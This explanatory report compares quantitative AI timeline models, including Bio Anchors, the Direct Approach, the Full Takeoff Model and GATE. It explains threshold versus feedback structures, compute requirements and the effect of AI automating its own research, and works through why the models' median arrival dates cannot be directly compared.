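# Threshold-Crossing and Feedback Structures in AI Timeline Models

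## What the models predict and why their dates cannot simply be compared

An AI timeline model gives a quantitative estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or economic effect. A common choice is transformative AI (TAI), which the researcher Ajeya Cotra described in 2020 as AI that changes the course of the world at least as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, is usually called Bio Anchors. In a 2022 visual guide to the report, the research institute Epoch AI said that Cotra's results had already informed work on AI governance.

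Forecasters can arrive at a date in several ways, such as surveying experts or extrapolating AI companies' revenue until it rivals world output. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents a new model and reviews earlier ones, calculates that revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing roughly fourfold annually, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Cotra and those who followed her started from computing power instead, because larger training runs have brought fairly predictable improvements and computation, unlike "data" or "ideas", has a standard unit.

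A compute-based model combines an estimate of how much computation it would take to train AI that reaches the milestone with a projection of how much computation developers will be able to put into a single training run each year. The model's date is the year in which the projection reaches the estimate.

### The quantities

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that a chip performs. Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its language model PaLM. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters usually measure growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Growth of 4 OOMs is a 10,000-fold increase, and a tripling is a little under half an OOM.

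Raw FLOP are an incomplete measure, since better algorithms get more out of each operation. Effective compute corrects for this: it is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a base year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the illustration that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. On that exchange rate, a run of 10²⁵ physical FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁶ effective FLOP in 2020 terms. He splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

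effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The factors multiply, so their growth rates in OOMs add. If software improves by 0.2 OOMs a year, hardware improves by 0.1 and spending grows by 0.2, effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year.

A model's requirement is the effective compute assumed to be needed to train AI that reaches the model's milestone. Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about 400 billion times the compute used to train PaLM (11.6 OOMs more), before accounting for better algorithms.

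With a constant growth rate the date follows from one division:

years to arrival = (log₁₀ requirement − log₁₀ starting effective compute) ÷ OOMs of growth per year

For illustration, if effective compute starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, it takes 24 years to reach a requirement of 10³⁶, which is 12 OOMs away. Lowering the requirement to 10³³ shortens the wait to 18 years. Keeping the requirement at 10³⁶ but raising growth to 0.75 OOMs a year shortens it to 16 years.

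In this example the growth rate is exogenous, meaning that the forecaster sets it outside the model and nothing AI does can change it. This is a threshold model, in which inputs follow a preset path and the milestone arrives when they meet the requirement. A variable is endogenous when other variables in the model determine it. Suppose instead that AI trained with 10³² effective FLOP is good enough at research to double the pace from 0.5 to 1 OOM a year. The first 8 OOMs still take 16 years, but the last 4 take 4 years instead of 8, so the milestone arrives after 20 years rather than 24. In a feedback model like this, AI short of the milestone changes the later growth of investment, research or both.

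Published models differ in the same way. As released in 2023, Epoch AI's Direct Approach model assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow by between 34% and 91% a year until it neared a ceiling, regardless of what AI could do before the milestone. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (FTM), AI that automates part of the economy raises economic growth, which makes spending on training grow faster too. If growth in output rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster.

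### The published dates

Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach are both threshold models. Cotra derived her requirement from the computation that brains and evolution have performed, and Epoch derived its own from scaling laws, which relate a language model's errors to its size and training data. Davidson set the requirement as Cotra did and added AI's contribution to research and economic growth. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) places AI development inside a model of the whole economy that also determines how much is invested.

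Several of the dates below come from secondary sources. The original Direct Approach median comes from Rose Hadshar, who reran the model with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the GATE date comes from the AI Futures review. One of the FTM dates is in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account on the model's website.

| Model | Published | Milestone | Structure | Date | Where the date comes from |
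|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 2020 | TAI | Threshold | 2052 | Median of the model's output |
| Bio Anchors | 2020 | TAI | Threshold | 2050 | Cotra's rounding of that median |
| Bio Anchors | 2020 | TAI | Threshold | 2053 | Median that Davidson quotes beside his own |
| Direct Approach | 2023 | TAI | Threshold | 2036 | Median at the 2023 defaults, average of five runs by Hadshar |
| Direct Approach | 2023, later revised | TAI | Threshold | 2029 | Median now on Epoch AI's page for the model |
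| FTM | 2023 | AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Feedback | 2040 | Davidson's parameter settings, as the AI Futures review reports; probably the playground |
| FTM | 2023 | As above | Feedback | 2043 | Monte Carlo median in Davidson's report |
| FTM | 2023 | As above | Feedback | 2044 | Single best-guess run, requirement about 10³⁶ FLOP |
| FTM | 2023 | As above | Feedback | 2045 | Monte Carlo median on the model's website |
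| GATE | 2025 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined | Feedback | 2034 | Median parameters, as the AI Futures review reports |

The four dates for the FTM need some explanation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which announced the model's website, distinguishes a playground, where visitors enter one value for each parameter and see the resulting path, from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn values for every uncertain parameter. The median is the year by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. It can differ from the date given by a single run with every parameter at its central value, and this alone can account for the difference between 2043 and 2044.

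The two Monte Carlo medians, 2043 and 2045, probably come from different versions of the simulation, because the website and Davidson's report also differ on the median time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The website gives 3.6 years and the report gives 2.9. The 2040 figure is harder to trace. Davidson notes that developers can often make up for a smaller training run by letting the trained system compute for longer on each problem, and that including this substitution brings his best-guess dates forward by about five years. That would move 2044 to 2039, so the 2040 figure most likely reflects the playground's settings with the substitution switched on.

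The year 2050 also has two sources. It is Cotra's rounded median and the date Davidson gives for Bio Anchors when he fixes the requirement at about 10³⁶ FLOP to compare that model with his own best-guess run. Anyone who compares 2050 with 2043 is therefore probably comparing either a rounded median or a single run with the median of a simulation.

All of these medians come from very wide distributions. A tenth of the FTM's Monte Carlo runs reach full automation before 2030, and a fifth take until after 2070. Bio Anchors gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, and its probability does not reach 90% until after 2100. Epoch warned that the Direct Approach's output is not its staff's overall view of when TAI will arrive.

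The older dates are also not current forecasts. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and the FTM gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer data.

### Why subtracting the dates fails

The effect of feedback cannot be measured by comparing the models' median dates. Bio Anchors has no feedback and a median of 2053, while the FTM has feedback and a median of 2043, which suggests that feedback brings advanced AI forward by ten years. But the Direct Approach also has no feedback, and its 2023 median is 2036, so comparing it with the FTM suggests that feedback delays advanced AI by seven years.

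That cannot be how the mechanism works, because with everything else equal, extra research effort and money may bring the date forward or leave it unchanged, but they do not delay it. Other pairs from the table widen the range of differences. GATE's 2034 is 19 years before the latest Bio Anchors figure, while the FTM's 2045 is 16 years after the Direct Approach's revised median. Subtracting one model's date from another's captures the combined effect of all their differences, and these models differ in at least three ways besides structure.

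The models also differ in how much compute they assume is required. Epoch asked how much it would take to produce text, such as a scientific paper, that a human judge could not readily tell from an expert's. Cotra's comparisons with biology range from about 10²⁸ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning to about 10⁴¹ for all of evolution. When Davidson reran the FTM's Monte Carlo analysis with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, keeping the model's structure the same, the median date moved from 2043 to late 2033. That shift is nearly as large as the gap between the Bio Anchors and FTM dates.

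The models also assume different growth rates for their inputs. Cotra assumed algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, or 0.10 to 0.15 OOMs a year, and Davidson used a doubling time of two and a half years for recent progress. The Direct Approach's 2023 defaults set the baseline rate at 0.21 to 0.65 OOMs a year, before an adjustment for the difference between image recognition, where Epoch had measured progress, and potentially transformative systems.

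Hadshar's exercise isolates this factor rather well, because she kept the structure of Epoch's threshold model and replaced its figures for spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The median moved 29 years, from 2036 to 2065, when she used forecasts from the tournament's superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests. It moved to 2052 when she used forecasts from the tournament's experts. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by only 6% to 11% a year, and spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input.

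Epoch's own revisions moved its median earlier, from 2036 to 2029. In October 2023 it raised its assumed growth of both investment and algorithmic efficiency. Over the same months it made other changes, including fixing a bug and changing how it treats runs in which TAI does not arrive this century, so the seven-year shift cannot be attributed to faster growth alone. None of the changes introduced feedback. Convergence Analysis, a research group, varied the inputs for which Epoch had little empirical data and found that seemingly reasonable adjustments moved the median a few decades later. It concluded that the gap of about two decades between Epoch's and Cotra's default medians was less impressive than it looked.

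Finally, the milestones differ. Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach date TAI, while the FTM dates the point at which AI could readily replace people in all cognitive tasks, with enough chips available to run it at that scale. Davidson calls this a higher bar and says his comparison with Bio Anchors therefore understates how much his model shortens timelines. Changing the definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited in the AI Futures review, the median answer was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question described the milestone. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, forecasts the automation of AI research and development, which could come well before the automation of all cognitive work.

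Davidson's two medians, 2053 and 2043, are the closest thing in the table to a controlled comparison, because both use Cotra's distribution of requirements. But he raised the requirement by one OOM to suit his more demanding milestone, and he let spending on training grow faster than Cotra had. To measure the structural effect in the published models, one would need to keep the requirement, starting inputs and milestone fixed, switch feedback on, and record how far the arrival date moves. In the round-number example above, it moved four years, from 24 years away to 20.

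## Models in which growing compute crosses a fixed requirement

The division that gives a threshold model's date is easier to extend when written in symbols. With effective compute counted in OOMs (10²⁴ FLOP is 24), a training run that starts at E₀ and grows by v a year reaches E₀ + vt after t years, and so meets a requirement of R when

t = (R − E₀) ÷ v

A mistake about v costs more the further away the requirement is, because v divides the whole remaining distance.

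Nobody knows R, so forecasters give it a probability distribution. The chance that the milestone arrives by year t is then the share of that distribution which growing compute has already passed:

P(arrival by t) = P(R ≤ E₀ + vt)

Suppose that compute starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, as in the earlier example, and that R is equally likely to lie anywhere from 30 to 40. Arrival is impossible for the first 12 years. Compute then crosses a twentieth of the range each year, so the probability of arrival rises by five percentage points a year, reaching 50% after 22 years and 100% after 32. If compute grows by 0.75 OOMs a year instead, the probability reaches 50% after about 15 years and 100% after about 21. If growth is 0.5 OOMs a year but stops permanently at 10³⁷ FLOP, the probability never rises above 70%, because the remaining 30% of the distribution lies above the most compute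 developers will ever use.

Published models replace the straight line with a curve, E(t), but the calculation is the same.

### Bio Anchors

Cotra explained her model in a podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021). She counts AI as transformative if it makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling output every two and a half years instead of every 25. To get something she could calculate, she asked when a developer could afford to train one model that would have this effect once many copies were at work.

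Cotra bases her estimate of the requirement on the brain. Relying on a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, she assumes that each synapse fires about once a second and performs between one and ten operations each time, which gives around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole brain. She lowers this by about one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not match people at everything, then raises it by about two because human designs tend to be less efficient than their evolved counterparts. Her median model therefore performs about ten times as much computation per second as the brain.

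Three of her six anchors ask how much training a neural network of that size would need:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Experience with existing networks suggests that the number of data points needed rises roughly in proportion to a model's size. The middle term, the effective horizon length, is much harder to estimate. It is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A next-word prediction can be scored at once, but a match in the strategy game StarCraft may last ten minutes before either side wins. Cotra did not know which case training a transformative model would resemble, so she used short, medium and long horizons, each spanning three OOMs.

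The lifetime anchor instead counts the brain's computation from birth to age 32. Multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds gives 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Google used for PaLM. Cotra raises the median to about 10²⁸ to account for inefficient design and for the fact that existing systems are not transformative. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all our ancestors since the first neurons, assuming that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm. The genome anchor describes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, trained over long horizons. Epoch AI's guide to the report gives each anchor's median and the probability Cotra assigned to it.

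| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Parameters equal to bytes in the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
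| Neural network, long horizon | Data points of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All ancestors since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | – | 10% |

The weights are a matter of judgement, and Cotra told Filan that most of the criticism she had received was about them. She lowered the probability of small requirements because if a transformative model cost only a million dollars to train, somebody would probably have trained one. Weighting the anchors equally gave a similar median but quite different probabilities for the first five and ten years.

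Cotra then projected what developers could afford. Holden Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of the report for general readers, that in 2021, training a model ten times the size of the brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months per attempt would have cost about 10¹⁸ dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative models, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system that nobody has built. She also limited the total algorithmic improvement for each anchor, with tighter limits where the compute requirement was already low, and said she had basically nothing to go on in choosing these limits. For hardware,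 she assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling another six orders of magnitude, half of the 12 gained over the previous 75 years.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's argument about spending at length. Cotra starts with a training run costing $1 billion in 2025. The largest technology companies already held tens of billions of dollars in cash, and she thought they could borrow 10% to 50% of their market values, which were close to $1 trillion. She concluded that by 2040 one of them might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to build a transformative model, including about $100 billion on computation for the final training run. For later years, she used the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP, and Apollo, which cost about 3.6%, as reference points. She capped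 spending on a single run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Once spending reaches that cap, it grows with the economy at 3% a year.

To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, spending must double slightly faster than every two and a half years, the doubling time in the report's spreadsheet. With the spreadsheet's doubling time, spending flattens around 2050 at roughly $1 trillion. If algorithms, hardware and spending all double every two and a half years, each adds about 0.12 OOMs a year, and effective compute grows by 0.36 OOMs a year. Once spending growth slows to 3% a year, the total drops to about 0.25, so raising the requirement by one OOM delays the crossing by four years instead of a little under three. The ceilings on hardware and algorithms later slow growth further.

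Cotra ran a Monte Carlo simulation for the requirement but used a single value per year for each of algorithms, hardware and spending. Her probabilities therefore closely follow the general formula. The probability for each year is the share of the requirement distribution that effective compute has passed by then. When effective compute reaches 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, it has passed most of the weight on the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors and half of the weight on medium horizons, or roughly 45% of the total. Her one addition is to reduce the 10% chance that no anchor is enough to 3% by 2100, to allow for breakthroughs.

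During the interview she changed some inputs. With no algorithmic progress, the probability of TAI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%. When spending doubled every year, and so reached its cap around 2035, the probability rose to only 25%.

### The Direct Approach

The language models behind Epoch AI's requirement predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and their loss measures how poor the predictions are. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's laboratory DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a curve, often called the Chinchilla scaling law:

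loss = c + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of model parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. The constant c is the unpredictability of text, which training cannot remove. The other two terms make up the excess loss, which measures how far the model's text still differs statistically from human text. Both terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

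Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the next step as a game. A judge who knows how a human expert and an AI each write reads a text by one of them until 90% sure which of them wrote it. An ideal judge, who weighs all the evidence by Bayes' rule, gains evidence at a rate equal to the excess loss, so halving the excess doubles the amount of text the judge must read. Human judges are slower, by a factor of 53 according to the median guess in an internal poll of Epoch's staff. The staff also guessed how long the AI's text would have to remain convincing, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (a typical scientific paper has about 5,600).

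Suppose one paper is enough. An ideal judge would need 5,600 ÷ 53, or about 105 tokens, to spot the AI. Moving from even odds to 90% certainty takes 2.2 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9), so the excess loss must fall to about 2.2 ÷ 105, or 0.02. Reaching that loss would take a few times 10³⁰ FLOP with the best split between parameters and data, according to the scaling law.

The excess loss falls very slowly as compute grows. With the central exponents, cutting it tenfold takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, so requiring text to stay convincing over ten times the length raises the compute requirement by the same factor. The 80% range for length alone covers about 13 orders of magnitude of training compute. This is why Convergence Analysis found the model's dates so sensitive to the two guessed inputs. The Direct Approach's requirement therefore still depends heavily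 on opinion, even though its starting point is empirical.

Epoch AI calls the result a "soft upper bound". Epoch assumes that an AI is as competent as an expert if people cannot tell its scientific papers from the expert's. But an AI that fails this test might still automate science by working differently from human scientists, or transform the economy in some other way. Developers may also find ways to produce good reasoning that need less compute than imitating human text. The bound is soft because it depends on guessed inputs and on the scaling law holding for training runs far larger than those used to fit it.

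Epoch derived its estimate from this bound by moving every requirement closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ in orders of magnitude by 5/7, so a requirement of 10³² became 10³⁰. Epoch also adjusted the distribution because runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced TAI.

On the other side of the comparison are three projected inputs. Spending on the largest run starts from about $60 million and grows at a randomly drawn rate, subject to a ceiling:

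I = M × (1 − e^(−S/M))

S is what spending would be if its trend continued, M is the most anyone would spend on one run, and I is the spending the model uses. When S is much smaller than M, I is almost equal to S. When S equals M, I is 63% of M, and I never exceeds M. Epoch set M at 0.0137% to 1.46% of gross world product, again as an 80% range, which was about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. M rises as the world economy grows, by about 1.9% a year in the central case.

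For hardware, Epoch took an existing projection of the speed of leading chips and added gains from specialization, up to a factor of 250. It then divided the FLOP a chip performs over its lifetime by a price of $5,000 to get FLOP per dollar. For algorithms, Epoch adjusted the rate of progress measured in image recognition, lowering it by about a third at the median in the published specification. The algorithmic gains approach a limit with a median of about five orders of magnitude.

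TAI arrives in the first year in which

A × I × F > T

where A is now the improvement in algorithms, F is FLOP per dollar and T is the requirement. Taking logarithms turns this back into the condition that E(t) exceeds R. The difference from Bio Anchors is that every run of the simulation draws its own growth rates and ceilings as well as its own requirement, so the spread of dates reflects uncertainty about growth too.

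### What "exogenous" does and does not exclude

An exogenous path can bend or flatten, and a modeler can choose its shape by considering how investors will respond to progress, as Cotra did for spending in Bio Anchors. She told Filan that her spending figures assume people believe they have a good chance of building some extraordinary AI system. She also expected AI companies to grow as a share of the economy if progress continued, which would let them borrow more.

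But she drew only one curve for E(t), and it does not depend on how close E(t) is to R. In 2040, for example, the requirement is one OOM above the largest training run to date in one of the possible worlds in her distribution, and ten OOMs above it in another. AI is presumably far more useful and profitable in the first world. Yet a developer in either world will pay about $100 billion for a training run that year, and the price of hardware falls at the same rate.

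The same is true of the Direct Approach, even though one of its inputs depends on another. The spending ceiling follows gross world product, so faster economic growth would allow larger training runs. But Epoch draws the growth rate at random around a figure derived from an OECD projection, and AI progress during a simulation cannot raise it.

Existing AI capabilities affect the Bio Anchors forecast in one way. Cotra reasoned that if a transformative model were already cheap to train, less capable systems would be making more money than they were, which was partly why she thought small requirements unlikely. She guessed that her timelines would have been at least five years shorter if she had expected AI to arrive suddenly. Believing that useful AI comes before transformative AI therefore made her forecast later by shifting the distribution of R, whereas in a feedback model the same belief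 can make the forecast earlier by speeding up E(t).

### The case for the structure, and the main objection

A threshold model suits an early attempt at a problem because it has few parts, and anyone who doubts one of them can compare it with a trend or try another value. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra asked for comments on her work and wrote that she had concentrated on the structure of the framework and that many of the inputs were uncertain.

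Hadshar kept Cotra's requirement distribution and replaced her other inputs with the superforecasters' figures. The probability that enough compute for TAI would be available by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%. The largest part of the change came from spending, which the superforecasters expected to double every 8.4 years instead of every two and a half. By 2023, new data had shown that both the superforecasters and Cotra had misjudged the price of computation. The requirement, R, is harder to check because no trend reveals it before somebody reaches it, and it accounts for most of the uncertainty in Bio Anchors.

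Karnofsky defends Bio Anchors differently in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI in one enormous run of trial and error, and he thinks a lack of training data or suitable environments could delay it even when compute is plentiful. He writes that Bio Anchors, unlike a climate model, leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so it cannot identify the most likely year.

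Karnofsky argues that Cotra's model can still show which beliefs would be surprising. On Cotra's projections, by 2060 developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to deal with other obstacles. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He would normally put that at 60% to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks the burden of proof is on those who predict such a large change. He could sympathize with anything from 25% to 75%. By 2100 developers could afford to repeat all the computation of animal evolution, and he puts the probability of transformative AI by then at two-thirds. For arrival by 2036, he gives a probability of at least 10% and has little sympathy for anyone who goes above 50%.

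If AI speeds up its own development, arrival by 2060 or 2100 becomes more likely, so leaving out feedback does not weaken Karnofsky's claim that a later date would be surprising. But it could make his upper limit for 2036 too low. He acknowledges that Bio Anchors somewhat understates the case for 2036, because profitable applications could attract investment, which would improve algorithms and hardware and lead to more profitable applications.

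The bounding argument can tolerate a good deal of uncertainty about the requirement, but it needs fairly confident beliefs about growth, because slow growth is the greater threat to its later bounds. With the superforecasters' most conservative inputs, Hadshar found only a 31% chance that the compute for TAI would be available by 2100, slightly below the lowest figure Karnofsky could sympathize with. Someone who accepts those inputs has little reason to be surprised if TAI does not arrive this century.

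The main objection to threshold models is that they ignore the effects of AI systems built before the threshold is crossed. If effective compute grows by 0.36 OOMs a year, the largest training run one year before the crossing uses a little under half of the requirement. An AI system that close to transforming the economy would surely be worth a great deal of money and be of some help to researchers. In Bio Anchors, however, it has no effect on spending or research, so it doesn't speed up the growth of compute. Karnofsky points out that such a system could bring in cash and help make compute cheaper, which would pay for larger models that do more of both. The decisive training run would then be affordable earlier than Cotra projects.

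Cotra told Filan that a 50% chance of TAI by 2050 led her to expect impressive advances in several fields in 2030 and 2040, but her projections do not include the effect of such advances on later growth. Epoch AI cautions that models like its own can overstate the chance of especially long timelines. Leaving out the effect of earlier advances probably matters most when the requirement is high, because AI then spends many years being useful but still falling short, and the preset path flattens during those years.

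## AI that speeds up its own research

In the FTM, the growth of software and hardware efficiency depends on how much of the research AI can do. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. These formulas turn inputs such as labour and computing power into output. The two research functions can bring the milestone forward even if AI's success attracts no extra money.

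### From effective compute to research and back

The simulation moves forward in short steps. Each step starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the fraction of tasks that AI can perform in place of people (the automated share, f). Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so a task that took up 2% of all pay for cognitive work counts as 2% of cognitive tasks. His best guess is that AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10³² effective FLOP and all of them after one of 10³⁶. The effective FLOP gap is the distance between these two training runs, here 4 OOMs.

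The curve is flatter below 20%. The *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's full account of the model, sets the distance from about 1% to 20% at half the length of the gap, placing 1% automation near 10³⁰ FLOP. Each further OOM therefore unlocks more tasks than the one before. A task counts as automated only when there is also enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does it. This requirement rarely matters in research, because the field employs few people and the chips used for such a large training run could run a great many AI workers.

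Automation then raises research input, the amount of effective research work done in a year. The simplest version in the *Takeoff speeds report* is

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

where L is the number of human researchers and C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. When f is 0, only people count, and when f is 1, only AI does. C grows much faster than L, so research input grows faster as f rises. Suppose that human effort grows by 25% a year and C by 100%, both continuously compounded, as are the other percentage growth rates below. AI then adds f × 100% to the growth of research input, which overtakes the human 25% once AI performs about a quarter of the tasks. Davidson expects bottlenecks to push that point somewhat higher.

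More research makes software and hardware more efficient. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency doubles about 1.25 times for software and 5.2 times for hardware. The software figure is less certain because the best available data, from image recognition, gave 2.5, and Davidson halved it to match Cotra's lower estimate of the rate of progress.

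More efficient software further raises research input in two ways. It gives the next training run more effective compute, so the resulting AI can take over more tasks, and it lets the same chips run more copies of existing AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives each effect its own parameter. A 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ% and raises the research work AI does per unit of compute by η%. The human share in that model keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, whereas in the FTM it reaches zero when effective compute meets the requirement.

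Hardware research feeds back in the same way, but more slowly. Developers can install better software on every chip they own, but a better chip design is useless until a factory makes the chips. Hardware research also needs physical equipment, which the *Takeoff speeds report* counts as 30% of the work. Because progress depends on cumulative research, if annual spending suddenly starts growing faster, the price of computation takes more than ten years to fully reflect the change.

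### How much a given share of automation helps

Suppose AI automates half the tasks in AI research. The people who used to do them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. If AI at least matches the old human output on its tasks, twice as much of everything gets done. In general, automating a share f of the tasks multiplies research input by at least 1/(1−f).

AI can also do far more of its tasks than people ever did. How much this helps depends on how badly the remaining human tasks hold up the rest. Davidson represents the problem with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

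research input = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here x is the amount of work done on a task, and ρ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. As ρ approaches 0, the function becomes the simpler formula above, in which enough AI can raise research input without limit. When ρ is negative, there is a limit. With L people and no AI, x equals L on every task, and research input is L. After automation, x is L/(1−f) on the human tasks. If AI work is unlimited, x^ρ falls to zero on the automated tasks, so only the human ones contribute to the average:

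research input = [(1−f) × (L/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = L ÷ (1−f)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3 and the largest possible boost 1/(1−f)³.

| Automated share, f | Smallest boost, 1/(1−f) | Largest boost, 1/(1−f)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | about 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 64 |

The range is wide because its minimum is for AI that only replaces the work people used to do, and its maximum is for an unlimited amount of AI work. Davidson expects developers to run very many AI researchers, which would put the boost well above the minimum. He bases his value for ρ on economic evidence that he considers only weakly relevant.

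The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that automation's effect on growth depends on how quickly it happens. Automating 90% of tasks should raise output per person at least tenfold. A tenfold rise adds more than 20% a year to growth if it takes ten years, but less than 1% a year if it takes 300. The report uses this to explain why growth did not explode even though machines have already taken over most of the work people did in 1700.

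### Crossing the gap in half the time

A simple calculation shows what the smallest boost does to an arrival date. Let f rise evenly from 0 to 1 as effective compute crosses G OOMs, and let v be the speed without any help from AI, in OOMs a year. If AI multiplies the whole speed by 1/(1−f), then

speed = v ÷ (1−f)

After x OOMs, f is x/G, and the next small distance dx takes (1 − x/G) ÷ v × dx years. The factor (1 − x/G) falls evenly from 1 to 0, so its average is one half, and the whole crossing takes

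G ÷ (2v)

years. Without feedback it takes G ÷ v, twice as long. With G = 4 and v = 0.5, feedback shortens the crossing from eight years to four, and the milestone arrives four years earlier. Most of the saving comes late. The first 2 OOMs take three years instead of four, and the last 2 take one year instead of four.

With the largest boost, 1/(1−f)³, the crossing would take a quarter of the original time. Davidson compares a toy model of this kind with his simulations, in which automation speeds up the crossing by a factor of about 2.5.

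The toy model overstates the speedup because it accelerates every part of effective compute. Research can improve software and hardware, but it does not by itself increase the budget for a training run. If research accounts for only half of v, the speed is v × (0.5 + 0.5/(1−f)), and the crossing takes 61% of the original time. The toy model also ignores diminishing returns, which is a larger omission.

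### Why the boost fades

Doubling the amount of research does not double the speed of progress for good, because researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner. Economists often represent this with an equation that both *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) apply to AI:

S' = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, S' is its increase per year, and a is a constant. R now stands for research input, not the requirement. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research done in parallel. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as software gets better.

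Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth of S = a × R^λ ÷ S^β

If R grows at a steady rate g, software growth settles at (λ/β) × g, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast only at that rate. In the FTM, λ/β is 1.25 for software. When research input grows at 25% a year, software efficiency grows at about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

If AI permanently multiplies research input by m, the growth rate of S immediately rises by a factor of m^λ. But faster software improvement also makes S^β rise faster, which gradually brings growth back to its old rate. With m = 2, λ = 1 and β = 0.8, growth jumps from 31% to 62%, then falls to 51% after one year and 38% after four, even though AI still doubles research input.

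What remains is a head start. Research input that grows at a rate g would have become m times larger anyway after (ln m)/g years, so the boost amounts to bringing the research effort of that later year forward to today. In the long run, software reaches any given target

(ln m) ÷ g

years earlier than it would have done. Neither λ nor β appears in this formula. A high β makes a given amount of extra research less productive, but it also slows the progress that would have happened without the boost, and the two effects cancel.

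With m = 2 and g = 25%, the head start is 2.8 years, but it builds up gradually. With the same λ as before, a target reached one year after the boost comes 0.8 years early, one reached after four years comes 2.0 years early, and one reached after ten years comes 2.6 years early.

A timeline model's requirement is a level of effective compute, though, and chips and budgets may be growing as well. If they are, developers would have made up the missing software partly with more compute, so being ahead in software saves less time:

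years saved = (ln m ÷ g) × software's share of the growth in effective compute

If software supplies half the growth, doubling research input brings the milestone forward by about 1.4 years. This is much less than in the toy model, where doubling the pace of software would permanently raise the overall speed by half, saving 2.7 years of an eight-year wait and 5.3 years of a 16-year wait. With diminishing returns, the saving never exceeds 1.4 years, however long the wait.

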